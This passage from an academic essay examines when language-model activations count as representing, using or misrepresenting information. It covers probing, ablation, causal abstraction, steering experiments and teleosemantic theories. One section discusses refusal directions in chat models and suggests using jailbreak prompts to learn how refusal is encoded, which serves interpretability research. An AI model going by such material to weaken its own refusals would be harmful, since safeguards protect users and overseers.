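Gurnee and Tegmark evidently mean something stronger. A model that had only a direction for each country would carry ample information about latitude, and judging by Barenholtz's figure of 0.96 for country membership, a probe on it could score higher than a probe on any Llama-2 model. Yet they say that such a model would not represent space. They want the geometry to be in the model rather than supplied by the probe, and one way to test this is to see what the model does with the information.

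## When the network uses that information

A hypothetical network detects whether a picture shows a dog. Its hidden state is a pair of numbers, $(a, b)$. The first is 1 if the picture shows a dog and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 1 for an outdoor scene and 0 for an indoor one. Half the pictures show dogs and half are outdoors, and the two properties are independent. The last layer doesn't use $b$. It outputs "yes" if $a$ is above one half, "no" if it is below, and a random answer if it is exactly one half.

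A probe can read both properties perfectly. Suppose we erase each number in turn by replacing it with its average, 0.5. The network's accuracy stays at 100% when we erase $b$ but falls to 50%, which is chance, when we erase $a$. The network therefore uses the information about dogs but not the information about scenes, which no probe score could have shown.

Erasure can also miss information that the network uses. Suppose the hidden state contains a second copy of $a$, called $a'$, and the last layer classifies pictures by the average of the two copies. If we erase only $a$, the average is 0.75 for dogs and 0.25 for everything else, so the network still classifies every picture correctly. By this test, $a$ appears as unused as $b$. We have to erase both copies to bring accuracy down to 50%. Swapping reveals the use with a change to $a$ alone. If we replace $a$ with its value from a picture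 of the opposite kind, the copies disagree, their average is one half, and accuracy falls to chance.

Real networks contain a lot of redundancy of this kind. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares it to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at once, either of which would have been enough. He points out that researchers, unlike fire investigators, can rerun the event with one cause removed. But removing one cause at a time doesn't distinguish a backed-up state from an unused one, as $a$ and $b$ show. Researchers have to remove states in combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional state.

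### Harding's definition of use

Harding defines use in terms of erasure. A network uses the information that its activations carry about a property if removing that information, and nothing else, makes the output worse. Both "removing that information" and "nothing else" are hard to define for an activation with thousands of entries.

We know exactly what arithmetic the later layers do, but the arithmetic isn't labelled with properties such as "noun", so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. If the later layers are linear, for instance, suitable probes should be linear too. Among probes that predict a property equally well, she prefers the simplest.

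An intervention $T$ on an activation $h$ meets Harding's *ablate condition* if it makes every successful probe in the set less certain about $Z$:

$$H\big(g(T(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big) \quad \text{for all successful } g \in \mathcal{G}_Z ,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probe's prediction. Suppose a probe on the original toy network is 99% sure that a picture shows a dog. Its entropy is 0.08 bits. Replacing $a$ with 0.5 leaves the probe undecided and raises its entropy to one bit, so this intervention qualifies. Setting $a$ to 0 does not, although researchers often call this ablation too. It makes the probe 99% sure that there is *no* dog, and the entropy stays at 0.08 bits. In this network, a zero is a message like any other.

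The condition says "all" because a network may have backup copies of the information. In the network with two copies, erasing $a$ doesn't reduce the certainty of a probe that reads $a'$, so we haven't met the ablate condition and can't conclude anything from the unchanged accuracy. Researchers can't train every possible probe, so Harding suggests training several and treating them as a sample. She also mentions setting random parts of the activation to zero during training, so that a single probe has to learn to read every copy.

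The *control condition* covers "nothing else". For any other property $Y$, the intervention should leave the predictions of successful probes almost unchanged:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(g_Y(h) \,\|\, g_Y(T(h))\big) \approx 0 .$$

Harding's example is a sentence with a missing verb, "The man with the children [MASK] at us". BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". To test whether BERT uses the number of each noun, a researcher removes that information, and BERT then gives the two verbs about the same probability. This doesn't confirm that BERT uses number, because the same edit may have scrambled its information about which words depend on which, and that alone could explain the result.

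Harding calls an intervention that meets both conditions an *ablate intervention*. The network uses its information about $Z$ on a given input if an ablate intervention makes its output on that input worse by the task's measure of success.

This definition has some odd consequences. The ablate condition requires only some increase in uncertainty, which Harding counts as an advantage because small edits are less likely to disturb other properties. But in the toy network, lowering $a$ from 1 to 0.9 could make a probe slightly less certain without changing the answer, and someone who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use $a$. The definition also applies to one input at a time. If BERT rejects the sentence about waltzes because it mistook a noun for a verb, removing its information about parts of speech would probably improve the verdict. The definition would then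 imply that BERT doesn't use that information on that sentence, even though the information caused the mistake. Harding has a separate criterion for such cases.

### What experiments actually remove

Nobody can check the control condition for every property. Harding recommends checking a long list of them, since probes take little compute and don't require running the large model again. She also recommends choosing the smallest edit that works and comparing its side effects with those of random edits of the same size. If two properties are so closely correlated that no edit can change one without the other, she is willing to say that it is indeterminate which one the activations represent.

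*Iterative null space projection* is a popular way to approximate an ablation. Researchers train a linear probe to detect a property, then remove the components of the activations along the directions the probe uses, so that the probe no longer works. They train a new probe on what remains and repeat the process until no linear probe can detect the property.

This procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, so a nonlinear probe can still recover the property afterwards. If a network stores two random bits and its later layers use whether they differ, no linear probe succeeds at the start, and the procedure ends before it has removed anything. The procedure also removes too much, because it drives the linear probes' uncertainty to the maximum when the definition requires only an increase. If the directions for two properties aren't perpendicular, removing one also shrinks the other,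 and some overlap is inevitable once a network stores more properties than it has dimensions. Harding still finds the method useful as coarse evidence that a network uses a property.

The other common approach is to swap activations between inputs. Researchers find two inputs that differ in only one property, such as the same sentence with "he" and with "she", and insert the activation from one while the network processes the other. This works well where such pairs exist, but most properties can't be changed by replacing one word. It also assumes that the inserted activation is correct about the property. To explain BERT's error, we need to know what BERT would have done if its state had been correct about "waltzes". A swap shows only what BERT would have done with its state from another sentence, and whether that state was correct is the kind of thing we were trying to find out.

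Both methods also have trouble when the edited layer is far from the output. Backup components elsewhere in the network may hide the edit's effect, or the edit may push the activation outside its usual range and cause strange behaviour in later layers. Harding suggests checking how the edit changes the model's provisional prediction at each later layer. Researchers can get these predictions by applying the model's final step, which turns an activation into next-token probabilities, to the activation at each of those layers.

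Published claims often go beyond what such experiments support. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. For example, papers reported that swapping a set of components changed the output and then called that set "the" circuit for a behaviour, although other components might have worked just as well. The study was a pilot, and Joshi and colleagues read verbs such as "encodes" as causal, which the writers may not have intended.

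### One task or many

On Harding's account, a network's activations represent a property only relative to a task. Yetman thinks tying use to a single task in this way makes representations less useful in explanations than they should be. Someone's map of Toronto helps explain how they get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how they get between any other two places in the city.

Yetman gives four conditions that he considers jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent something, though he doesn't claim that all four are necessary. First, the state must carry information about the thing. Second, the system must be able to exploit that information, as a driver does when navigating by a map of Toronto. Using the map to mop up spilt milk wouldn't count, because that doesn't use the information it carries. Third, exploiting the information must enable robust behaviour related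 to the thing, that is, behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it doesn't represent the ink, because none of the driver's behaviour is related to ink. Fourth, the state must play a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Unlike Harding, Yetman doesn't require that the state be able to misrepresent.

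His main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without being given the rules or a board. Its moves were legal 99.99% of the time, and still 99.98% when researchers left a quarter of the game tree out of its training data, so it can't simply have memorised sequences. Researchers could use a linear probe on its activations to determine whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces or held one of the opponent's. When they added a vector that flipped one square from the opponent's to the current player's, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

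This is better evidence of use than a drop in accuracy, which almost any damage to a network can cause. Very few changes would make the network play correctly on a different board.

Yetman and Harding disagree less about tasks than they seem to. Yetman discusses an experiment in which BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on a shortcut, treating the second sentence as a consequence of the first if all its words appeared there. The shortcut works on the usual test sets and fails on sets designed to defeat it. Yetman says that whether behaviour based on the shortcut is robust depends on the task and the environment we are asking about. His account therefore requires someone to choose the range of situations that count, much as Harding's requires someone to name a task. He is right that a state which supports many tasks explains more than a state which supports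 one, but under his conditions representation still depends on a choice made by the person giving the explanation.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The Othello experiment tested whether the network works out the legal moves from the state of the board. *Causal abstraction* generalizes this kind of test. Researchers write down an algorithm with named variables and pick a part of the network to stand for each variable. They run the network on one input, replace the chosen part with its value from a second input, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce on the first input if the corresponding variable had the value it takes on the second. The proportion of matches is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. If it is high, they say the network implements the algorithm.

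The value of a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train an *alignment map* $\phi$, a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They swap a few of these coordinates and use $\phi^{-1}$ to turn the result back into an ordinary activation. Usually $\phi$ is a rotation, in keeping with the linear representation hypothesis, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

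In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that the test is uninformative without such a restriction, because for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some alignment map matches the two perfectly. The theorem also assumes that there are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which is true of text, and that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, which Nikolaou and colleagues showed for most language models. Every possible output must be reachable from some activation at each layer, and the network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to stand for the algorithm's variables.

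This works because an activation that differs for every input identifies the input. A flexible enough map can look up the input from the activation, compute whatever variable the algorithm calls for, and store it in its own coordinate. After a swap, the map can compute which answer the algorithm requires and select an activation that makes the network produce it. The map does all of the algorithm's computation, and the network only needs to have a distinct activation for each input and an activation that produces each output.

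Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. One of their tasks uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names repeat in the same order or in reverse. With a nonlinear map, the researchers matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also matched it to trained models too small to have learned the task. These cases go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network succeeds.

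In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that had not appeared in its training data. Its accuracy was low, which shows that its success had depended on the names it was trained on. They suggest that generalising to new inputs should count for much more in such tests. They also compared maps over the course of training a model with 410 million parameters. The linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned the task, while a powerful nonlinear map had near-perfect scores throughout. They say that this result inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't turn the intuition into an argument.

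Given the theorem, saying that the network uses variable $Z$ means little until we specify which alignment maps we allow. We also need a reason for allowing them that doesn't depend on the accuracy score. Harding's requirement that probes resemble the later layers suggests such a reason. If a map does something those layers could never do, its success tells us little about them.

However, restricting the maps to linear ones isn't enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. But a linear map can combine it with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined coordinate then makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose the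 verb, with "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman".

The original toy network can be misread in the same way. Describe its state with the coordinates $u = b$ and $v = a - b$, which is a reversible linear map. Now replace $u$ with its value $b^*$ from another picture and keep $v$ fixed. Converting back gives

$$a_{\text{new}} = v + b^* = a + (b^* - b) .$$

An indoor picture without a dog has $a = b = 0$. If the other picture is outdoors, the swap changes $a$ to 1 and the network answers "yes". Whenever the swap changes $b$, the network answers "yes" if the other picture is outdoors and "no" if it is indoors, as if "outdoors" meant "dog". But $b$ has no effect in this network. The map has moved information from $b$ into $a$. We can detect this by erasing $b$ on its own, or by noticing that half of these swaps give $a$ a value of 2 or −1, which no picture produces.

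Such a spurious feature is harder to expose in a real model, where a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects probably has other effects. *Parasite Features* reports spurious features in language models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and adding two-digit numbers, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Some definitions restrict the maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, defines representations through causal abstraction with linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. That would rule out the present form of the map I just described for the toy network, but it would still allow rotations, which can also produce parasites.

 

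*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each variable is. A claim that a *particular* state carries a variable needs a further argument.

### Directions that drive an output

The candidate states discussed so far all respond to something in the input. Some prominent directions, however, are known mainly for their effect on the output. For example, adding a certain vector to a chat model's activations makes the model refuse requests. Neither Harding's account nor Yetman's fits this case well, because Harding discusses properties of inputs and Yetman explicitly sets aside states whose function is to bring something about.

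Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example to show how little each kind of evidence supports. If a probe on some layer predicts refusals, then refusal is decodable there, but an earlier layer might be detecting something else that causes both the activation and the refusal. If steering with a vector changes the refusal rate, the vector is a "control handle" for the prompts tested, but it may mix several concepts or work through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. They think saying the model *represents* refusal requires evidence of a stable internal variable that transfers to new kinds of prompt and combines properly with the rest of the computation.

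This leaves open whether such a variable would represent the request as harmful, something more like an instruction to refuse, or both. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests, could help separate these possibilities. If the direction stays active when a jailbreak succeeds, it looks more like a description of the request, but if its activity falls, it looks more like part of the decision to refuse.

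Suppose the direction concerns only the decision to refuse. It might then represent refusing, or it might only trigger it, as a switch turns on a lamp. Ward (2026) proposes a way to tell the difference in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. She calls states that shape what a system does *directive*, and argues that some of them are mere triggers. For example, the firing of a nerve cell in the spine makes a muscle contract, but it can do so in only one way, and we can fully explain the contraction without mentioning a command.

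On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could produce that outcome through different behaviours. Her example is a state in the brain's premotor cortex that leads to grasping. The movements of the fingers and the path of the arm vary with the object and the starting position, but the result is a grasp each time. Mentioning the outcome helps explain why such different movements occur. "Specific" means roughly that fine changes in the state produce fine changes in the outcome. Parts of the brain that maintain balance contribute to throwing a ball, but they don't represent throwing, because they contribute to nearly everything else.

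Ward's condition suggests an experiment on refusal, though she doesn't discuss it. A vector might only make the model likely to begin with "I'm sorry", with the rest of the refusal following from those words. Researchers could test this by blocking the model's usual opening phrases while they steer it. If the model then helps with the request, the vector only triggered those phrases. If it refuses in other words, or declines to run a program when it is acting as an agent, the vector has the flexibility that Ward requires. Researchers would also have to check that the vector affects refusal specifically, because a vector that turned the output into gibberish would also prevent the model from helping.

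The weak point of this test is deciding what counts as a different behaviour. Ward admits that a heart beating 80 times a minute could count as behaving differently from one beating 90 times, in which case even a heartbeat would represent something. She suggests that the purpose of the explanation might settle this, or that behaviours might differ only if the system that responds to the state treats them differently, but she doesn't fully work out either answer. The problem is worse for language models, because two refusals that differ only by a comma are different strings of text. A change of wording is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than refusing by a quite different kind of action.

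Other philosophers connect directive content with behaviour in almost the opposite way. On one view based on signalling games, a signal is a command if its receiver always responds with the same act, and a description if the receiver responds differently in different situations. Ward replies that these philosophers assume the signal is a representation and ask only which kind it is. That seems right, so a tight link between a vector and an output can't show that the vector has any content. Directive content isn't true or false, so if the refusal direction has it, a model that complies despite an active "refuse" state has failed to carry out an instruction rather than made a factual error.

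### Does "used as information" assume content?

Harding defines use in terms of the entropy of a probe's predictions, the change in other probes' predictions, and a score for the output, without mentioning content. The researcher supplies the labels for $Z$ and the measure of success, and both could be lists attached to a set of inputs. So if the pictures that show dogs are exactly the ones that show leads, the definition can't distinguish dogs from leads, just as a probe can't distinguish verbs from words ending in "-s" when the two always coincide.

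Yetman brings content in more openly. He points out that information isn't a substance and has no causal powers, so a system can't literally use it. He says a system exploits information when its behaviour depends on the state "in a content-relevant way". His test for this is whether behaviour changes appropriately *given* the state's supposed content. He leaves it to others to explain where content comes from, and his account would be circular if it were meant as that explanation.

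We can describe his experimental evidence without the word "content". In the Othello case, editing a state changed the model's predictions from the legal moves on one board to those on another. This is a systematic match between changes to activations and changes to outputs, which a diagram of the board helps us track. The match is more impressive than a correlation, but the kind of causal mediator that Krakauer and Ramsey prefer, according to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, could also produce it.

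The word "as" in "the network uses $a$ as information about dogs" suggests that the last layer acts on $a = 1$ as we might act on a report that there is a dog, so that something has gone wrong if there isn't one. Suppose that $a$ is 1 for a picture of a wolf. The network answers "yes", and erasing $a$ raises its chance of being right about that picture from zero to one half. The experiment shows that $a$ caused the wrong answer, but not whether $a$ wrongly indicated a dog, or correctly indicated a dog or a wolf and the last layer wrongly treated that as a dog.

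## When a network's state counts as wrong

We can call the dog detector's state $a$ wrong about the wolf only if there is a standard that $a$ can fail to meet. Neither $a$'s correlation with dogs nor its effect on the answer provides that standard.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), philosophers often regard the capacity for error as essential to representation. A state counts as the belief that today is sunny only if it would be false when today isn't sunny. Since indication leaves no room for error, Dretske proposed that a representation is a state whose *function* is to indicate something. This allows for error because things can fail to perform their functions. A damaged pineal gland, for example, still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it no longer can.

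Dretske's example of a natural mistake involves ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets steer them towards magnetic north, which takes them down to the oxygen-free mud they need. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like an error, but it is one only if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud and not just magnetic north.

Ruth Millikan explains what a signal means by what its users need. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the splash means danger, and a splash without danger is a false alarm. On her theory, many splashes could be false alarms, as long as real danger accompanied them often enough for the beavers' ancestors to benefit from diving. Whether a particular splash is correct is therefore a separate question from how well splashes correlate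 with danger.

### False, noisy and absent states

A clock that is set exactly ten minutes fast is always wrong, yet it carries complete information about the time. A clock whose hands jump about at random carries less information, although it is sometimes right. A clock with no hands carries no information, but it isn't wrong either.

Harding draws a similar line between a false representation and a missing one. If a network's activations carry no information about a property, they don't represent it. When a network misrepresents a property, its activations as a whole do carry the information, but the later layers treat one particular activation as a sign of the wrong label. Noise is variation across many inputs that has nothing to do with the property. It can cause a false state on one input, but it isn't itself true or false.

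Suppose a probe gives even odds on whether "waltzes" is a noun or a verb, when it is in fact a noun. The activation is undecided, and the entropy of the prediction and its KL divergence from the truth are both one bit. If the probe is instead 95% sure of "verb", the entropy falls to 0.29 bits, so the activation is more informative by Harding's measure. But the divergence from the truth rises to 4.3 bits, and the activation looks wrong.

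### Harding's definition

Harding wants a network's use of information to help explain its successes, and misrepresentation to help explain its failures. Her test for misrepresentation is an edit that moves an activation towards a chosen label. An intervention $T$ meets her *modify condition* for a label distribution $q$ if it brings the prediction of every successful probe closer to $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, g(T(h))\big) < \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, g(h)\big) \quad \text{for all successful } g \in \mathcal{G}_Z .$$

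An intervention that also meets the control condition, so that probes for other properties hardly change, is a *modify intervention*. A *correct intervention* is a modify intervention whose target is the true label. On Harding's definition, an activation misrepresents a property if a correct intervention improves the output by the task's own measure.

For the picture of the wolf, the true label for "dog" is "no". Changing $a$ from 1 to 0 changes the answer to "no", so $a$ misrepresented whether the picture showed a dog. If we choose the property "dog or wolf" instead, $a$ already matches the true label and there is nothing to correct. We can apply the definition to any property we name, but it doesn't determine which one to use.

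### Correcting "waltzes"

To test whether BERT rejected "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represented "waltzes" as a verb, researchers would pick an activation, such as the one at "waltzes" in a middle layer. They would train several probes to predict parts of speech from that layer and check them on new sentences. If this explanation is right, the probes should predict "verb" at "waltzes". If they predict "noun", the mistake must be elsewhere, and the researchers would try another layer.

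They would then edit the activation. Harding suggests that existing methods based on gradients come close to a correct intervention. The gradient of a probe's loss shows which small change to the activation would most improve the probe's prediction, so researchers repeatedly take a step of size $\alpha$ in that direction:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha \nabla_h \,\mathrm{loss}\big(\text{noun},\, g(h)\big) .$$

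An edit aimed at one probe might change only that probe's output, so other probes for the same property should also shift towards "noun". The outputs of probes for other properties, such as which word is the subject, should not change.

Finally, the researchers would measure the probability that BERT gives to "grammatical", which should rise if the explanation is right. If it stays the same, BERT may still have taken "waltzes" for a verb at that layer, but that wasn't why it rejected the sentence.

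The probability of "grammatical" might also rise because the edit pushes any sentence towards that label. A modify intervention on a different sentence would help to rule this out. In "John waltzes across the room", "waltzes" is the only verb, so moving its activation from "verb" to "noun" should make BERT assign a lower probability to "grammatical". If the same kind of edit raised the probability for both sentences, the rise would have little to do with parts of speech.

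The example also shows a problem with correcting one property at a time. As a noun, "waltzes" is plural, but as a verb it goes with a singular subject. If BERT encoded it as a verb, it may also have encoded it as singular. Changing only the part of speech could then leave "waltzes" encoded as a singular noun, which English doesn't have. Researchers could treat part of speech and number as a single property, but they would have to know in advance which errors occur together.

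### False states behind right answers

A false state can also produce a correct answer. Suppose BERT's later layers follow a bad rule that rejects any sentence with a noun straight after "danced", and BERT misclassifies "tangos" in "Mary danced tangos" as an adverb. The two mistakes cancel out, and BERT accepts the sentence. If we correct the state to "noun", the bad rule applies and BERT rejects the sentence. The correction makes the output worse, so by Harding's definition the original state did not misrepresent "tangos", even though every probe classifies the word as an adverb.

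Storing a property in reverse counts as a mistake only if it is a one-off. If a network always stored the property in reverse and its later layers always reversed it back, nothing would be false. The network would be using an unusual code, like someone who knows their clock is ten minutes fast and subtracts ten minutes. A probe trained on the activations would learn the same code.

The definition seems to conflate an activation being false with it harming the output. Harding's informal description suggests a way to separate them. We could call an activation false whenever the later layers use it as a sign of the wrong label, whether or not this harms the output. But then we would be relying on probes alone to determine how the later layers use it, and the change in output was supposed to be the check on the probes.

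### Accurate states behind wrong answers

The opposite case is easier to find in real models. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six base models, trained only to predict text, and versions of them further trained as assistants. The models judged whether statements were true, including negated statements. Linear probes could recover the truth of negated statements at or near ceiling in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers. The further training repaired those answers. By the middle layers, the repair lay in the activations at positions after the statement, although in earlier layers the activations for the statement itself also contributed.

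Laubrock distinguishes encoding a property from reading it out into an answer. Baker and colleagues allow for a similar distinction when they describe "misuse" of a state. In their example of the person in prism glasses, the visual system still carries usable information about where an object is, and the error could lie in how that information guides the hand. If so, the visual state isn't necessarily false, even though the person reaches to the wrong side.

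Harding's explanation of BERT's error therefore fits some failures poorly. If the state was accurate and the later layers failed to use it or used it incorrectly, there should be nothing in the state to correct. An experiment from 2026 shows that the situation is more complicated.

### Repairing an answer from inside

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave language models lists that paired nouns with action words. After some filler text, each prompt ended with a question about which action was paired with one of the nouns. The researchers drew new pairs every time, so a model couldn't answer from what it had memorised in training. The repair experiment used six pairs, so a random guess would be right about 17% of the time.

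They trained a probe to predict the right action from the activation at the end of the prompt. They also averaged the activations for each action. Whenever the probe's prediction differed from the model's answer, they subtracted the average for the model's action from the average for the predicted action. They scaled this difference to half the activation's length, added it to the activation, and ran the remaining layers as usual. The procedure did not use the true answer for the prompt being repaired.

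In a second version, they steered towards the true answer, which comes closer to Harding's correct intervention. In a third, they steered by the same amount in a random direction. The table shows the accuracy before and after steering towards the probe's prediction, and the share of wrong answers that each version corrected.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Repaired: towards probe's prediction | Repaired: towards true answer | Repaired: random direction |
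|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 94% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 69% | 65% | 88% | 7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 96% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 54% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 94% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 18% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% | 91% | 38% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 100% | 18% |

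Steering towards the probe's prediction raised accuracy in all eight models, by 16.8 percentage points on average. It also made between 3% and 36% of the originally correct answers wrong, because the probe makes mistakes too.

Steering towards the true answer repaired most failures in most of the models. If the edit left other properties alone, which the researchers did not test with further probes, Harding's definition implies that the activations behind those failures misrepresented the right action. But the probe had apparently decoded the right action from many of them already, since steering towards its prediction was enough to repair two thirds of Pythia-1.4B's errors. In those cases, steering strengthened information that the activations already contained.

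Harding's definition can count a state as false even when probes already predict the right label from it. The modify condition requires only that an edit move a probe's prediction closer to the truth, so raising the probability of the right label from 90% to 99% counts as a correction. One remedy is to require that the probes predict a wrong label before the edit.

Harding could also reply that the probe is at fault. Her probes are meant to stand in for the later layers, and a probe that finds the right action when those layers act on the wrong one is a bad stand-in. This reply is reasonable up to a point, but if we discard every probe that disagrees with the output, every wrong answer will come with a false state, and the false state will no longer explain the answer. We need independent evidence of how the later layers respond to the activation. Ravulapalli and colleagues provide a little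 evidence of this kind. They found that the output is no less sensitive to the relevant direction when the model gets the answer wrong, so the later layers still respond to it. Why those layers still produce the wrong action is unknown.

The experiment is also a weaker test of misrepresentation than the one proposed for "waltzes", because it corrects the answer itself. Pushing an activation towards the right answer near the output is bound to help. When the researchers did this in the final block to check that their code worked, it repaired at least 99% of errors in every model, but that doesn't show that the final block had misrepresented anything. The "waltzes" test would correct a word's part of speech, which is a different property from whether the sentence is grammatical. If that correction changed BERT's verdict on the sentence, we would learn something about how BERT reached it.

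Researchers also have to be careful about what counts as an improvement. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, steered models that had to choose between calling a software tool, asking for clarification, answering directly and declining. On 87 prompts, Qwen3-8B called a tool when it should have declined. Steering changed 52 of these decisions, correcting 38 and turning the other 14 into different mistakes. In Phi-3.5, steering produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, even though 52 of the 93 correct decisions it was applied to became wrong. An average gain like this doesn't show which of the model's states were false, and Harding's definition applies to one input at a time.

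Elsewhere, repairs have mostly failed. Basu (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, reports that probes on a Qwen model distinguished hazardous cases from benign ones with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's output lagged 53 percentage points behind. Each of four methods of intervening on the model corrected at most a minority of its errors. Such a failure doesn't prove that the states were accurate, because the edit may have used the wrong direction or a place in the network with little influence over the answer. The latter seems to be true of DeepSeek-Coder, since steering it towards the true answer repaired only 18% of its errors.

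### Yetman's two maps

Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of his conditions for representation because he thinks accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto so that its north points south will reliably get lost. Someone whose map is right only about the highways can cross the city without trouble by keeping to them.

Harding has an answer to both cases. Her definition concerns how the later layers treat an activation, which corresponds to how this driver reads the map. The driver arrives if we turn the map the right way up, so relative to this driver, the map misrepresented which way to go. In the highway case, Harding can reply that her claims are always relative to a task. Correcting the side streets wouldn't improve a drive along the highway, so the map misrepresents nothing that matters for that task. Yetman expects this second reply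 and rejects it, because he wants a representation to explain behaviour across many tasks.

The first reply implies that the same map can be right for one driver and wrong for another. That is odd for a map, because mapmakers and their conventions determine what it shows, and a driver can misread it. It is less odd for an activation, because no convention determines what an activation means, and only the network's later layers respond to it.

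Yetman's argument shows that we can't explain a failure by pointing to a false state without also saying how the system uses it, but it doesn't show that a state can represent without being able to misrepresent. Harding's criterion requires only that a state *could* misrepresent, and Yetman needs the idea of error to describe a map that is mostly wrong.

He also objects that knowledge is a kind of representation and can't be false. But a person who knows that it is raining is in a state that could have occurred on a dry day. We wouldn't have called it knowledge then, though it would still have been about rain.

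### Where the standard comes from

In Harding's definitions of both use and misrepresentation, the researcher supplies the labels and the measure of success. This is enough for testing an explanation, but it doesn't make a state wrong independently of the researcher's purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the corresponding point that a theory that uses functions to explain where aboutness originally comes from can't rely on functions that depend on what someone intends.

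The training loss looks more independent of interpretation. Engineers choose it, but training then adjusts the weights to reduce it, whatever anyone later thinks the activations mean. However, a language model's loss measures how well the model predicts text, and some of that text is false.

Suppose the question "Can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?" appears many times in the training data, followed by "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20% of the time. The true answer is "No". A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 80% has the lowest possible average loss on that word, 0.72 bits. Now suppose that one of the model's internal states stands for whether the wall is visible, and that correcting it cuts the probability of "Yes" to 10%. The loss rises to 2.69 bits. The same correction makes the output worse if we judge it by the loss, but better if we judge it by whether the user gets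 a true answer. The original state therefore counts as false only by the second standard.

One of Harding's hypothetical examples shows that people can disagree even about the correct label. Asked who was unwell in "The doctor told the patient she was unwell", GPT-3 answers "the patient". When "he" replaces "she", it answers "the doctor". Harding suggests that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male. The sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender, so a researcher might set the true label at even odds. If most of the doctors in the training texts are men, a state that leans towards "male" could lower the loss, but users who want the model to treat people fairly would call it a mistake.

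"The training loss" doesn't refer to a single standard. Most models have had more than one kind of training. BERT learned to fill in missing words and to tell whether one sentence followed another before anyone trained it to judge grammar. GPT-3 had no special training for questions about doctors and patients. Harding notes that the tasks researchers want to explain need not be ones the model was trained for, and she leaves open whether learning from examples in a prompt should also count.

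How a network uses an internal state does not by itself settle when that state is wrong. Baker and colleagues describe a hand that closes on empty air because some internal state had the effect it would have had if an object were there. Similarly, we could say that an activation stands for "noun" if the later layers respond to it in a way that suits a noun. What the activation stands for would then depend on the network's behaviour rather than on a researcher's list of labels. But a response suits a noun only if it leads to a good result, and something still has to determine which results are good.

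The later layers' response to a state can also change while the state stays much the same. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, some written by people and some by AI, to a model's training data. Afterwards the model was better at telling whether a person or an AI had written newspaper and textbook passages, but its answers about chat messages were systematically reversed. Probes on the texts themselves changed little. If the later layers' response determines what a state stands for, training can make a state false without changing the state itself.

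A network's organisation can show at most that two of its states conflict. In the dog detector with two copies of $a$, one copy might be 1 and the other 0 for the same picture. If both stand for "dog", one must be wrong, but the arithmetic doesn't show which. For the picture of the wolf, the arithmetic shows only that $a = 1$ leads to "yes". That answer is wrong if the detector's task is to find dogs, but correct if its task is to warn a farmer about anything that might chase the sheep.

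## Which property a state represents

Deciding whether the dog detector's state represents "dog" or "dog or wolf" is an instance of what Jerry Fodor called the *disjunction problem*. He raised it in 1987 against the idea that a state represents whatever causes it. In the example that Landau and Keren discuss, a state usually activates for dogs but sometimes for a horse in poor light. We would like to call the horse case a mistake. But if a state represents its causes, this one represents "dog or badly lit horse", and activating for the horse is correct. The same reasoning turns any other error into a correct response.

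Saying that a state represents whatever causes it under ideal conditions doesn't help much, because we have to know what the state represents before we can say which conditions are ideal for it. Good light is ideal for detecting dogs, but useless for a state whose function is to detect badly lit horses.

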